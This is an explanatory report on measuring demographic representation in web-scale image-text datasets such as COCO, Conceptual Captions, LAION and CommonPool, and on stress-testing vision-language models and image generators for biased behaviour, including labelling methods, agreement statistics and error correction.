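# Auditing image-text datasets for demographic patterns and testing models for biased behaviour

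## What is an image-text dataset, and when is it demographically biased?

An image-text dataset is a collection of images paired with text, which developers use to train models that connect vision and language. The largest collections hold billions of pairs, nearly all from the public web. The text is usually alt-text, the description a web page supplies for screen readers and search engines. Many of the images show people. In LAION-400M, one of the best-studied collections, more than a quarter of the images contain at least one clearly visible person (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025). Nobody selected those people by gender, age, ethnicity or activity, so researchers measure afterwards who appears, how often, and next to which words. Researchers also test the finished models for biased behaviour. Both the measurements and the tests compare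 a count with some standard, and the choice of standard can reverse the result.

### From written captions to scraped ones

In the 2010s, people wrote the captions. The standard example is COCO, which has over 330,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, each with five captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write them. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, use at least eight words and not give anyone a proper name. Having to pay for careful captions for every image keeps such datasets small.

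Google's Conceptual Captions (about 3.3 million pairs) uses filtered text from the web instead of captions written for the dataset. Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, extracted alt-text from billions of web pages, then used software to discard most of it and rewrite the rest. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, give the example of "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart", who both become "actor", which removes a clue for anyone who later wants to count men and women from the captions. Conceptual 12M loosened the filters and reached 12.4 million pairs, but its captions were less accurate. Raters judged 76.6% of a small sample a good fit, compared with 90.3% for the earlier set. Developers still use Conceptual 12M, which *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists among the training sources of a current image generator.

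The jump in scale came with CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. OpenAI released the model but not the dataset. LAION, a community organisation, set out to build an open equivalent and published 413 million pairs, described in *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021). Within weeks, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the dataset and reported in *Multimodal datasets* that it contained pornography, slurs and racist stereotypes. Critics had examined labelled image collections before, but this audit made scraped image-text datasets an object of study.

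Larger datasets followed anyway. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text (the subset known as LAION-2B). In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs, for a competition in which entrants try to select the best training subset from it. Their own selection, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs.

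### How a web-scale dataset is made

LAION-5B and CommonPool both draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes a snapshot of around three billion web pages roughly every month. A program reads the pages' code, finds every image that has alt-text and saves the image's address with the text. For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues ran such a program over the snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and had about 88 billion image-text pairs after removing duplicates. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion.

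Dataset builders then clean the data. LAION's pipeline drops alt-text shorter than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. Teams differ in how they handle unsafe material. For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues deleted every pair that their classifiers flagged as sexually explicit, obscene or threatening, about 19% of the total, which left 13.6 billion. They then removed near-copies of images in their test sets, which left 13.1 billion pairs, drew 12.8 billion of those at random and blurred the faces. The LAION-5B team tried to remove illegal content but only tagged other unsafe images, about 3% of the total, and let users decide whether to exclude them.

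The last step, CLIP-filtering, deals with text that has little to do with its picture. There is a lot of it. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those that had some carried useless words such as "blank". CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers u and the text into another list v, and the filter computes their cosine similarity:

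s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The pair stays if s reaches a fixed cut-off. The LAION-400M team chose a cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples. For LAION-5B it was 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else. These cut-offs are stricter than they look, since only 30% of CommonPool reaches 0.281 with the same version of CLIP. In LAION-5B, the filter removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion candidates. CommonPool comes without CLIP-filtering, so Hong and colleagues could compare the pool before and after filtering. They found that the filter removes pairs about some groups more often than others.

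LAION and the DataComp team distribute their datasets as lists of links to images. Images go offline, so two people who download the same dataset a year apart get different sets of images. Girrbach and colleagues recovered 90.7% of LAION-400M in September 2022. LAION-5B was withdrawn in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. A later release, ReLAION, is still in use. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.95 billion ReLAION records before the preparation of training data for a new image generator and 1.19 billion after.

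In recent image-text datasets, the text has changed more than the images. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) took images from LAION-2B and a similar collection and used another model to write new captions. It kept the original alt-text only as an occasional alternative where its CLIP score was high. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach in reducing 2.9 billion raw pairs to an open dataset of 103.8 million. The images still show the same people, but the new captions reflect the captioning model's own patterns of description. An audit of the old alt-text therefore covers only part of what a 2026 model learns from.

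### What the models do with the pairs

An image-text matching model such as CLIP scores how well a text fits an image. It has one network for images and one for text. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for wrong pairings. After training, a user can give the model a photograph and several candidate texts, such as "a nurse" and "a doctor", and choose the text with the highest score. If the nurses in the training pairs were mostly women, the model may give "nurse" a higher score when the person in the photograph looks like a woman. Developers also reuse the image network to process images in other systems. *TuringViT* (2026) describes one such network, which its developers trained like CLIP on filtered and re-captioned images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B.

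An image generator turns text into a picture. Diffusion models, a common type that includes Stable Diffusion, learn by removing artificial noise from training images, using the captions as a guide. Given a prompt, they start from pure noise and work towards a picture that fits it. The prompt "a nurse" does not specify gender, age or skin tone, so the model has to fill them in. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B and uses CLIP to encode prompts, so it can pick up demographic associations from either the training data or CLIP.

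A vision-language assistant takes an image and a question and answers in words. It usually consists of an image network joined to a language model, with the two trained together on image-text pairs. For *Youtu-VL* (2026), developers gathered open collections, filtered them by CLIP score, removed unsafe items, kept extra examples of rare subjects and wrote new captions. The language model is also trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, so when an assistant guesses that the woman in a hospital photograph is a nurse, the guess may come from that text rather than from any image dataset.

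### Gaps, associations and intersections

Auditors work with perceived attributes, which are the gender, age, skin tone or ethnicity that an observer or classifier assigns to a person based on appearance. These may differ from the person's identity. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had crowd workers label 35,347 people in images from Conceptual Captions for *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), and their counts are useful for illustrating the definitions.

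A representation gap is the difference between a group's share of a dataset or output and its share in a stated reference. The workers labelled 35.1% of the people as women and 63.6% as men. Against a reference of one half, women's gap is 35.1 − 50 = −14.9 percentage points. (Garcia and colleagues themselves use "gap" for men's share minus women's, which gives 28.5 points. Figures from different papers often need this sort of conversion.)

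A dataset contains a stereotyped association when a group appears with a role, word or theme more or less often than expected from its overall share. In the same data, 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women were doing sport. Men are 63.6% of the people and women 35.1%, so every hundred people include about 17.1 men doing sport (0.636 × 26.9) and 1.8 women doing sport (0.351 × 5.1). Women are therefore between 9 and 10% of the people doing sport. The same calculation shows that they are 53% of the people posing. Adding women to the dataset would close the representation gap, but both associations would remain if the new pictures showed women doing sport and posing at the same rates.

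An intersectional group is a group of people who share two or more demographic attributes, such as Black women. Garcia and colleagues counted 13,651 White men and 823 Black women, roughly 39% and 2% of everyone labelled. Auditors have to count such groups directly because their sizes can't be calculated from single-attribute totals. For example, half the people in a dataset could be women and half could be over sixty, without any of the women being over sixty.

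### Biased compared with what?

A set of 100 pictures of nurses might include 80 that show women. Women make up 85% of nurses worldwide, according to the World Health Organization's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025). The table compares that figure with other references; its two training-data rows are invented for illustration.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Difference for the 80% set | Verdict |
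|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +30 points | too many women |
| World population | about 50% | +30 points | too many women |
| The world's nurses | 85% | −5 points | too few women |
| Training data with 90% women among its nurses | 90% | −10 points | the model weakened the pattern |
| Training data with 70% women among its nurses | 70% | +10 points | the model amplified the pattern |

A national workforce is another possible standard. In a country where women were 75% of nurses, the same pictures would again show too many women. Equal shares and world population give the same result here only because roughly half the world's people are women. They give different results for age. With five age bands, equal shares would give people over 65 a fifth of the pictures, but they are about a tenth of the world's population. A dataset with 15% would therefore have too few older people by the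 equal-shares standard and too many by the population standard.

Published results show the same reversal. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compares two image generators against Finland's workforce. In occupations where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, 46.8% of DALL·E 3's images showed women, and 98.3% of Ideogram's did. By equal shares DALL·E 3 is close to ideal on these jobs and Ideogram is about as lopsided as it could be; by the workforce it is the other way round. (Equal shares do not rescue DALL·E 3 in general, since in gender-balanced occupations only 3.2% of its images showed women.)

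Even a workforce figure involves choices. US statistics have no single category for "cleaner", so *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) combines janitors (29% women) with maids and housekeepers (89%) to get a reference of 46% women. The generators in that study showed 8 to 20% women, which is too few by any of these figures, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points, depending on the generator and the reference. The choice of statistic also matters. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between men's share of each profession and men's share of the generated images, but the images exaggerated the imbalances. A high correlation shows that the professions rank in much the same order, and it would stay high even if the images showed every male-dominated job as entirely male.

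Comparing a model's output with its training data can show how much bias the model added. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion's pictures with LAION-5B and finds that the pictures' gender bias is about equal to the dataset's for "coach" and smaller for "designer". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) measures an average amplification of 12.57%, but notes that training captions often mention a person's gender while test prompts leave it out, so part of the difference may come from the wording. In this report, bias amplification always means a stronger association in a model's output than in its training data. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) uses the term differently, calling a bias "amplified" when the majority gender's share of the generated images exceeds its share of the US workforce.

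None of these references is neutral, so a claim of bias is incomplete without a stated reference. Matching the workforce is a test of accuracy, but the workforce long excluded some people, and that exclusion is part of what critics of stereotyped images object to. Requiring equal shares reflects an aim about visibility, which is reasonable for a stock-photo tool but odd for a historical archive.

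### Auditing the data and testing the model

A dataset audit measures what a dataset contains. For example, an auditor could collect every image whose caption mentions a nurse and count the nurses' perceived genders. A stress test is a set of inputs chosen to reveal a specific biased behaviour in a trained model, with a rule for scoring the outputs. For example, a tester could ask an image generator for a hundred pictures of "a nurse" and count the perceived genders in those.

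Bias in a dataset is easy to confuse with bias in a model. Birhane and colleagues first used a public search page for LAION-400M, where harmless queries returned pornography. But the page used CLIP to choose its results, so CLIP's matching may have caused the problem. They therefore found every caption containing the search word and counted how many also had sexual terms in the caption or the image's URL. Unlike the search results, this count measures the dataset independently of the model.

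An audit alone cannot show that a model learned a pattern in its training data. Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models from simple counts in LAION-400M, but the counts did not explain the rest. A stress test alone shows only how a model responds to the inputs tested, so finding no bias for twenty occupations is weak evidence that there is none for another. A stress test also cannot identify the cause of a bias. A demographic skew in generated images of nurses could come from the scraped pairs, the CLIP filter, later fine-tuning, or software that rewrites the user's prompt.

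Outsiders can often only stress-test a model because they cannot audit its training dataset. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Into the LAION's Den* that independent auditors cannot access the datasets behind models such as DALL·E and Google's Imagen, while the public can use some of the models through paid interfaces. With open datasets, researchers can do both, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence concerns LAION and the models built on it.

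## How is a dataset of hundreds of millions of images sampled and labelled?

Image-text datasets come without demographic information, so auditors have to add it. They choose which images to examine, find the people in them, and label each person's perceived gender, age, skin tone or ethnicity. Labelling is harder than choosing enough images. In an audit of LAION-5B, two widely used classifiers were run on the same faces, and their estimates of the share of men differed by about nine percentage points or more.

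### Choosing the images and finding the people

Hand-labelled samples are small because human labour is expensive. Garcia and colleagues paid for labels on 18,889 images, less than 1% of Conceptual Captions. Software can label far more images, but researchers must still download them. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links, roughly 0.02% of the dataset. Hong and colleagues sent 100,000 images from CommonPool to Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. Girrbach and colleagues labelled every image they could download from LAION-400M.

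Most of the images show no people, so a detector first has to find the ones that do. Some detectors look for bodies and others look for faces, which means they miss anyone who is turned away from the camera or whose face is hidden. Rekognition found faces in about 18,000 of the 100,000 CommonPool images. To tie each image to one gender and age, Hong and colleagues then kept only the 11,000 with exactly one face, which excluded group photographs.

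Auditors also discard people who appear too small in an image to label. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues required a face of at least 48 by 48 pixels, and Garcia and colleagues required a region of more than 5,000 pixels. An audit therefore describes only people who appear large enough, and it will undercount any group that more often stands in the background. This may happen in practice, because even among the people who passed Garcia and colleagues' cut-off, lighter-skinned people took up more of the picture on average than darker-skinned people, and older people took up more than children.

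### What each labelling method misses

The cheapest method is to search the captions for words such as "man" and "woman". In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) compared this method with crowd workers' labels on COCO, a dataset whose captions were written by paid writers. Earlier researchers had used caption words to assign a gender to 5,413 of the images. The workers' labels matched 66.3% of these and contradicted only 1.4%. For the remaining 32.3%, the workers' answers gave no reliable single gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. The bigger problem is that the caption method misses most images. Of the 10,780 images for which the workers' answers gave a clear gender, it had correctly labelled only 3,591, or a third.

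Caption words work even less well for race. Zhao and colleagues found that COCO's caption writers mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, so a count of racial terms would miss nearly everyone, and white people most of all. Hong and colleagues dropped "white" and "black" from their analysis of CommonPool after finding that the words mostly described clothes. A caption also applies to the whole image, so if it mentions a woman and the picture shows three people, an auditor cannot tell from the caption which of them it describes.

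Crowd workers judge the picture itself, and they can decline to answer. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the workers' gender label was "unsure" for 26.6% of the 28,315 people. Workers disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces, and people whose appearance didn't fit a gender stereotype, such as women with short hair. To catch careless work, Zhao and colleagues hid five images with known answers in every batch of fifty. Such checks don't remove workers' assumptions about what a man or a Latino person looks like, and no one can afford hundreds of millions of judgements.

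Face classifiers make the same sort of judgement automatically. FairFace learned from the dataset described in *FairFace* (2019), whose makers set out to balance it by race, gender and age. DeepFace is a popular open-source alternative. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues collected the accuracy figures that accompany the two tools:

| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94% correct | 97.44% correct |
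| Race | 93.7% correct for White faces, 75.4% for others | 68% correct |
| Age | 60% in the correct age band | off by 4.65 years on average |

The columns are not a fair comparison of the tools, because DeepFace's gender and age figures come from IMDB-WIKI and FairFace's come from a different dataset. Both classifiers also use fixed categories that leave out non-binary people and poorly fit people of mixed ancestry. FairFace mislabels the race of about 6% of White faces and about 25% of other faces.

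Hong and colleagues used CLIP itself to label faces. They took the Chicago Face Database, which has photographs of 597 people who reported their own gender and race, and used CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. They did the same for each face from CommonPool and found the database photographs with the most similar numbers. The face was then given the most common gender among the seven closest photographs and the most common race among the five closest. On 160 held-out photographs from the same database, the method got every gender right and 90.6% of races, but it got race right for only 65% of Latino women.

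It also matched Rekognition's gender label for 95.4% of 5,514 CommonPool faces. These were only the faces whose seven neighbours all had the same gender, about half of the total, so the comparison leaves out the difficult cases. Hong and colleagues treat the results as showing how CLIP groups people, which suited their aim of studying how a CLIP filter treats those groups. The labels are less suitable for an auditor who wants to know who is in the pictures, because any stereotype in CLIP can affect them.

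The newest method asks several vision-language assistants a multiple-choice question and keeps a label only when they all give the same answer. Different models make different mistakes, so unanimous answers are more reliable than any one model's. However, the method discards people who are hard to classify, which matters a good deal in the audit of LAION-400M.

### PHASE: three workers for every person

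Garcia and colleagues labelled part of Conceptual Captions and named the labels PHASE (Perceived Human Annotations for Social Evaluation). They took all the images with people from the dataset's small validation set and a random subset from its training set. The object detector YOLOv5 proposed regions that might contain a person. The researchers then checked the regions by hand and removed those with no person, with several people, or with a drawing instead of a photograph. This left 35,347 regions.

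Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each region, in three rounds. For age and gender, and then for skin tone and ethnicity, they saw only the cropped person, so that the setting could not influence their answers. For emotion and activity, they saw the full picture with a box around the person, because a crop often hides what someone is doing. The majority answer became the label. If all three workers gave different answers, the region was labelled "disagreement".

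To measure how consistent the workers were, Garcia and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that give the same answer. Pₑ is the share that would match if raters answered at random but used each category as often as they actually did. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

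For gender, all three workers agreed on 92.5% of the regions, and exactly two agreed on another 7.1%. All three pairs of workers match when everyone agrees, and one pair matches when only two workers agree, so the average share of matching pairs is P = 0.925 + 0.071/3 ≈ 0.949. The labels were 63.6% men and 35.1% women, so the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ ≈ 0.636² + 0.351² ≈ 0.528. This gives κ = (0.949 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.89, the value that Garcia and colleagues report.

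The same arithmetic, run backwards from the published kappas, gives the chance agreement for the other attributes.

| Attribute | All three agree | Pairs that agree | Agreement by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 95% | 53% | 0.89 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 86% | 67% | 0.59 |
| Ethnicity, eight groups | 50.9% | 64% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six levels | 27.1% | 47% | 30% | 0.24 |

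Two workers chose the same half of the skin-tone scale 86% of the time, close to the figure for gender. However, most people in the sample have lighter skin, so workers would match 67% of the time by guessing, which lowers κ to 0.59. On the full six-level scale, workers struggled to tell neighbouring levels apart, and lighting can shift a person's apparent skin tone by a level. Garcia and colleagues therefore mostly use the two-way split.

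A high kappa shows that the raters are consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same way. Of the 84 workers who filled in a survey about themselves, 73.8% were from the United States and only 14.3% had one of the three darker skin tones. Garcia and colleagues suspect that similar backgrounds raised the agreement on ethnicity. Zhao and colleagues tested for a similar effect in their COCO skin tone labels and found no sign that workers' race affected their answers. Two workers of the same race differed by 0.870 levels on average, and two workers of different races by 0.857. This result may not apply to ethnicity, which depends more on cultural knowledge and which workers outside the platform might see differently.

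### Labelling all of LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues had to label a dataset about a hundred times the size of Conceptual Captions. They used large models to label a few million people, trained small, fast classifiers on the best of those labels, and ran the classifiers on everyone else.

A newer detector, YOLO11, drew boxes around 276.8 million people (an appendix to the paper gives 267.4 million). The researchers kept boxes in which the detector had low confidence, because a later step can discard a false box but can't recover a missed person. When an annotator checked 200 images, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. The detector could also have missed some groups more often than others. It found a slightly higher share of the men than of the women on PHASE, and the reverse on FACET, another labelled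 collection. Girrbach and colleagues concluded that these differences came from the test collections.

The researchers next had to decide how small a person could appear in an image and still be labelled reliably. They took 1,286 people from PHASE whose gender human annotators had already labelled, shrank the pictures step by step, and used a vision-language model to label gender at each size. With the shorter side at 30 pixels, the model still matched the human labels 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.8. Below that size, its labels became unreliable. LAION-400M's images are 256 pixels wide, so a person at the 30-pixel cut-off is fairly small. The cut-off still removed more than a quarter of the boxes, leaving 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

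To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) each label 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed (for boxes with both) or unclear. They shuffled the order of the lettered options, since models tend to favour some letters. All three models agreed on about 73% of the boxes, and from these the researchers picked 25,000 for each answer. LLaVA almost never answered "mixed", so they used a different third model for that group and filled the last quarter of it with boxes on which only two models agreed. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the 100,000 boxes, starting from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The classifier correctly labelled 97.2% of the held-out boxes, 95% of the people in PHASE and 90% of those in FACET. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall on FACET to mistakes in its human labels.

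Labelling race took more work because some groups are rare in the dataset. The researchers searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models chose the group that the search word suggested. A person found through the word "India", for example, had to get the label "South Asian" from all three models. They trained the race classifier on 20,000 boxes per group, plus 20,000 that all three models had labelled unclear, and it reached about 87% accuracy on held-out boxes.

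These accuracy figures may not hold for the whole dataset, because the held-out boxes had passed the same unanimity test as the training boxes. That test kept 33.5% of the boxes for Black people but only 2.7% of those for Latino people. The classifier correctly identified 91% of the Latino test boxes, one of its better results, but three models and a caption had already agreed on the label for each of those boxes. It probably does worse on the 97% that the test excluded.

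Human validation gives a better idea of the classifier's performance. Two annotators labelled 648 people, chosen to cover every gender and race label that the classifiers had given. For race, the average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was 0.638 between a human and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, though neither figure is high. The humans and the classifier had trouble with the same distinctions, such as East Asian and Southeast Asian, or White, Latino and Middle Eastern. Both kappas exceed the 0.41 in PHASE partly because the researchers chose people by the classifier's labels instead of sampling them regardless of label.

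For gender, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women. They differed over the "unclear" cases, where the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing although the person was mostly hidden. For race, the classifier answered "unclear" more often than the annotators did, and it gave that answer for more than half of all the people in LAION-400M. This can distort the racial shares among the remaining people if it happens more often for some groups than for others, and Girrbach and colleagues found signs that it does. In the test set, White people were labelled "unclear" more often than others. Across the whole dataset, however, boxes with a high score for "Black" also tended to have a high score for "unclear", which suggests that the classifier may label some Black people "unclear" too. The net effect on the shares is unknown.

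### Sampling error and labelling error

Sampling error arises because an auditor examines only part of a dataset. For a share p measured on n people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is widest when the proportion p is one half. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had 37,331 faces from the English part of LAION-5B, so their margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/37,331) ≈ 0.0051, or ±0.51 percentage points. Four times as many faces would halve the margin.

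A larger sample reduces sampling error but not labelling error, because a classifier that mistakes some women for men will do so in a larger sample too. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of faces as men, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% as men. Both processed the same faces, so sampling can't explain the gap.

The classifiers' published error rates can't explain the difference either. If FairFace gets 6% of genders wrong and DeepFace 2.56%, they can disagree on at most 8.56% of the faces, so their estimates of the share of men can differ by at most 8.56 points. The actual difference is over nine points, so at least one classifier must make more mistakes on LAION's faces than on its own test set, and we can't tell which from how often they agree. Both classifiers find more men than women, but the size of the gap is uncertain by far more than half a point.

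An auditor who knows a classifier's error rates can correct for them. Suppose that 5% of the people in a dataset belong to some group. The classifier recognises 75% of the group's members (its sensitivity) and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the group (its false-positive rate). The reported share is then

0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0375 + 0.0475 = 0.085

The classifier misses a quarter of the group, yet the group's estimated share is 8.5% instead of 5%, because the other groups are so much larger that even a low error rate among them adds many people. More than half of the people labelled as members of the group (4.75 of every 8.5) don't belong to it. This also distorts any later study of the roles in which the group appears, since most of the pictures would show people from other groups.

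To recover the true share, the auditor solves the equation for it:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.085 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 0.05, or 5%. With several groups, the auditor replaces the two rates with a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others, then solves for all the shares together.

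The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. In the example, a reported share of 8.5% would mean a true share of 7.6% if the false-positive rate were 3%, but 2.2% if it were 7%. Sampling error with 37,331 faces would move the corrected figure by only about 0.4 points. The error rates also have to come from pictures like those in the dataset, since the disagreement between FairFace and DeepFace shows that a tool's published accuracy may not apply to other pictures. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report the uncorrected shares and leave a check against human or self-reported labels to future work. For an audit of this kind, a few thousand carefully hand-labelled faces from LAION would be more useful than another million links.

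### Getting hold of the data

Failed downloads cause another kind of error. Of the 1,004,277 images that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled, they could download 464,161, or 46%. They compared each file with the fingerprint stored in the dataset, so they know these are the original images, but they can't know what the missing ones showed. If men were 57% of the people in the downloaded images but only 50% in the missing ones, and both sets showed the same average number of people per image, men would be about 53% of the people in the original dataset. The margin of ±0.51 points doesn't include this error.

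Datasets also change or disappear. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the cleaned version, so their results describe a slightly different collection from the one that earlier auditors studied and that the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on. Withdrawal has limited effect because, as Hong and colleagues point out, copies of withdrawn datasets keep circulating and appearing in published research, and models already trained on the data stay in use. They also see a drawback to withdrawing open datasets, since companies can go on using similar private ones that no outsider can check.

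For private datasets, the main legal tool is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In January, the AI Office (2025) presented a draft form with a free-text box where developers had to describe the "linguistic, regional, demographic and other relevant characteristics" of the data. The final form, released in July, still includes demographic characteristics, according to the law firm Shoosmiths in *AI transparency a legal turning point*. One aim, stated in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is.

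Under the same notice, a summary is unlikely to contain figures an auditor could use. Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their sources, and they give the amount of data only in three very broad ranges. For some items, including the characteristics of the data, they need only provide information that is relevant and "practicable to obtain". A developer that has never counted the people in its images could probably meet the requirement with a sentence or two. If it doesn't publish a proper summary, it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

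Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Office was due to start enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

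### Should auditors label race and gender at all?

The most direct objection to these labels is that a photograph shows hair, clothes and facial features, but not a person's gender or race. Auditors reply that they measure perception and draw conclusions only about groups. This is a good answer for studying stereotypes, because a model that learns to connect "nurse" with a certain look has learned from appearances, whatever the identity of the people in the pictures. It is a weaker answer for checking whether a dataset includes a group that observers can't recognise. Girrbach and colleagues use only two genders, and acknowledge that this adds to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets. They made this choice because neither people nor models reliably recognise non-binary people by sight. In FACET, human annotators labelled fewer than 1% of people as non-binary.

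The usual racial categories are also a problem because they mix skin colour (Black, White), geography (East Asian) and ethnicity (Latino). Critics argue that each dataset labelled this way makes the categories look more natural than they are, and that later researchers will treat them as fact. Automatic labelling adds to this concern because it applies one set of judgements to 200 million people. Girrbach and colleagues accept most of the criticism. They describe race as a social construct and say that assigning people to racial categories can be harmful. But they argue that models already associate these categories with crime, poverty and much else, and that nobody can trace where a model learned these associations without labelling the data in the same terms. They would prefer future datasets to let people describe themselves, though this is hardly possible for images scraped from the web.

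Other people could also misuse the labels. A file that links millions of photographs to a perceived race, or the classifier that produced it, would help someone build a surveillance or profiling tool. Girrbach and colleagues therefore share the gender and race labels and the trained classifiers only on request, with people who accept terms of use. They made the boxes and the written descriptions of each person public, which weakens the restriction because the descriptions often include the same information. One published example begins "The highlighted person is a woman with dark, curly hair".

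Other auditors have been more open. Garcia and colleagues published the PHASE labels with each worker's answers, so that others can study where the workers disagreed. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues provide links to their images together with the estimated age, gender, race and emotion of each face. This lets other researchers repeat the analysis, but it also lets anyone with the file look up a stranger's photograph and see a guess at that person's race.

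## Who appears in the datasets, and whom does filtering remove?

In the five datasets below, men outnumber women, and White people are the largest group wherever auditors labelled race. The direction of these gaps is much more certain than their size, because the audits counted different things and left different numbers of people unlabelled.

| Dataset | What the auditors counted | Men | Women | Neither label | Women among those labelled | White |
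|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 28,315 image regions | 47.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% | 33% | no race labels |
| Conceptual Captions | 35,347 image regions | 63.6% | 35.1% | 1.3% | 36% | 62.5% |
| LAION-400M | 199.9 million person boxes | about 42% | about 35% | about 23% | 45% | about 28%, with more than half unclear |
| LAION-5B | 79,902 faces | 57–61% (FairFace), over 70% (DeepFace) | 39–43%, under 30% | none | 39–43%, under 30% | 50–60% |
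| CommonPool, before CLIP-filtering | about 11,000 images with one face | 59% | 41% | none | 41% | 66.8% |

Whether COCO or Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced depends on whether people without a gender label are counted. From these figures, Garcia and colleagues concluded that the web-crawled Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than the hand-captioned COCO. Men lead women by 28.5 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and by 23.7 in COCO. But more than a quarter of the people in COCO have neither label, and including them in the total makes the gap smaller. Among labelled people, women are 33% in COCO (23.7 out of 71.1) and 36% in Conceptual Captions (35.1 out of 98.7), so COCO is more unbalanced by this measure.

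The same reversal happens with skin tone. The gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people is larger in Conceptual Captions (64 points) than in COCO (52.9 points). Among people with a skin-tone label, however, the darker-skinned share is also larger in Conceptual Captions, at about 16% compared with about 12% in COCO. Neither calculation establishes which dataset is more skewed, because the gender and skin tone of unlabelled people are unknown. If everyone in COCO without a gender label were a woman, women would be a slight majority there.

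The unlabelled share matters even more for race. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the boxes in LAION-400M. White people make up 28% of all boxes but more than 56% of those with a race label, about four times as many as the next group, Black people. In LAION-5B the figure for White people is 50 to 60%, so the two datasets probably differ much less than the raw figures suggest.

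The unit counted also affects the result. A photograph of a men's football team adds eleven men to a count of bounding boxes, one to a count of images, and nothing to a count of images with a single face. In LAION-400M, men outnumber women by a smaller margin when Girrbach and colleagues compare images that show only men with images that show only women. Men and women appear together in 17% of the images with people.

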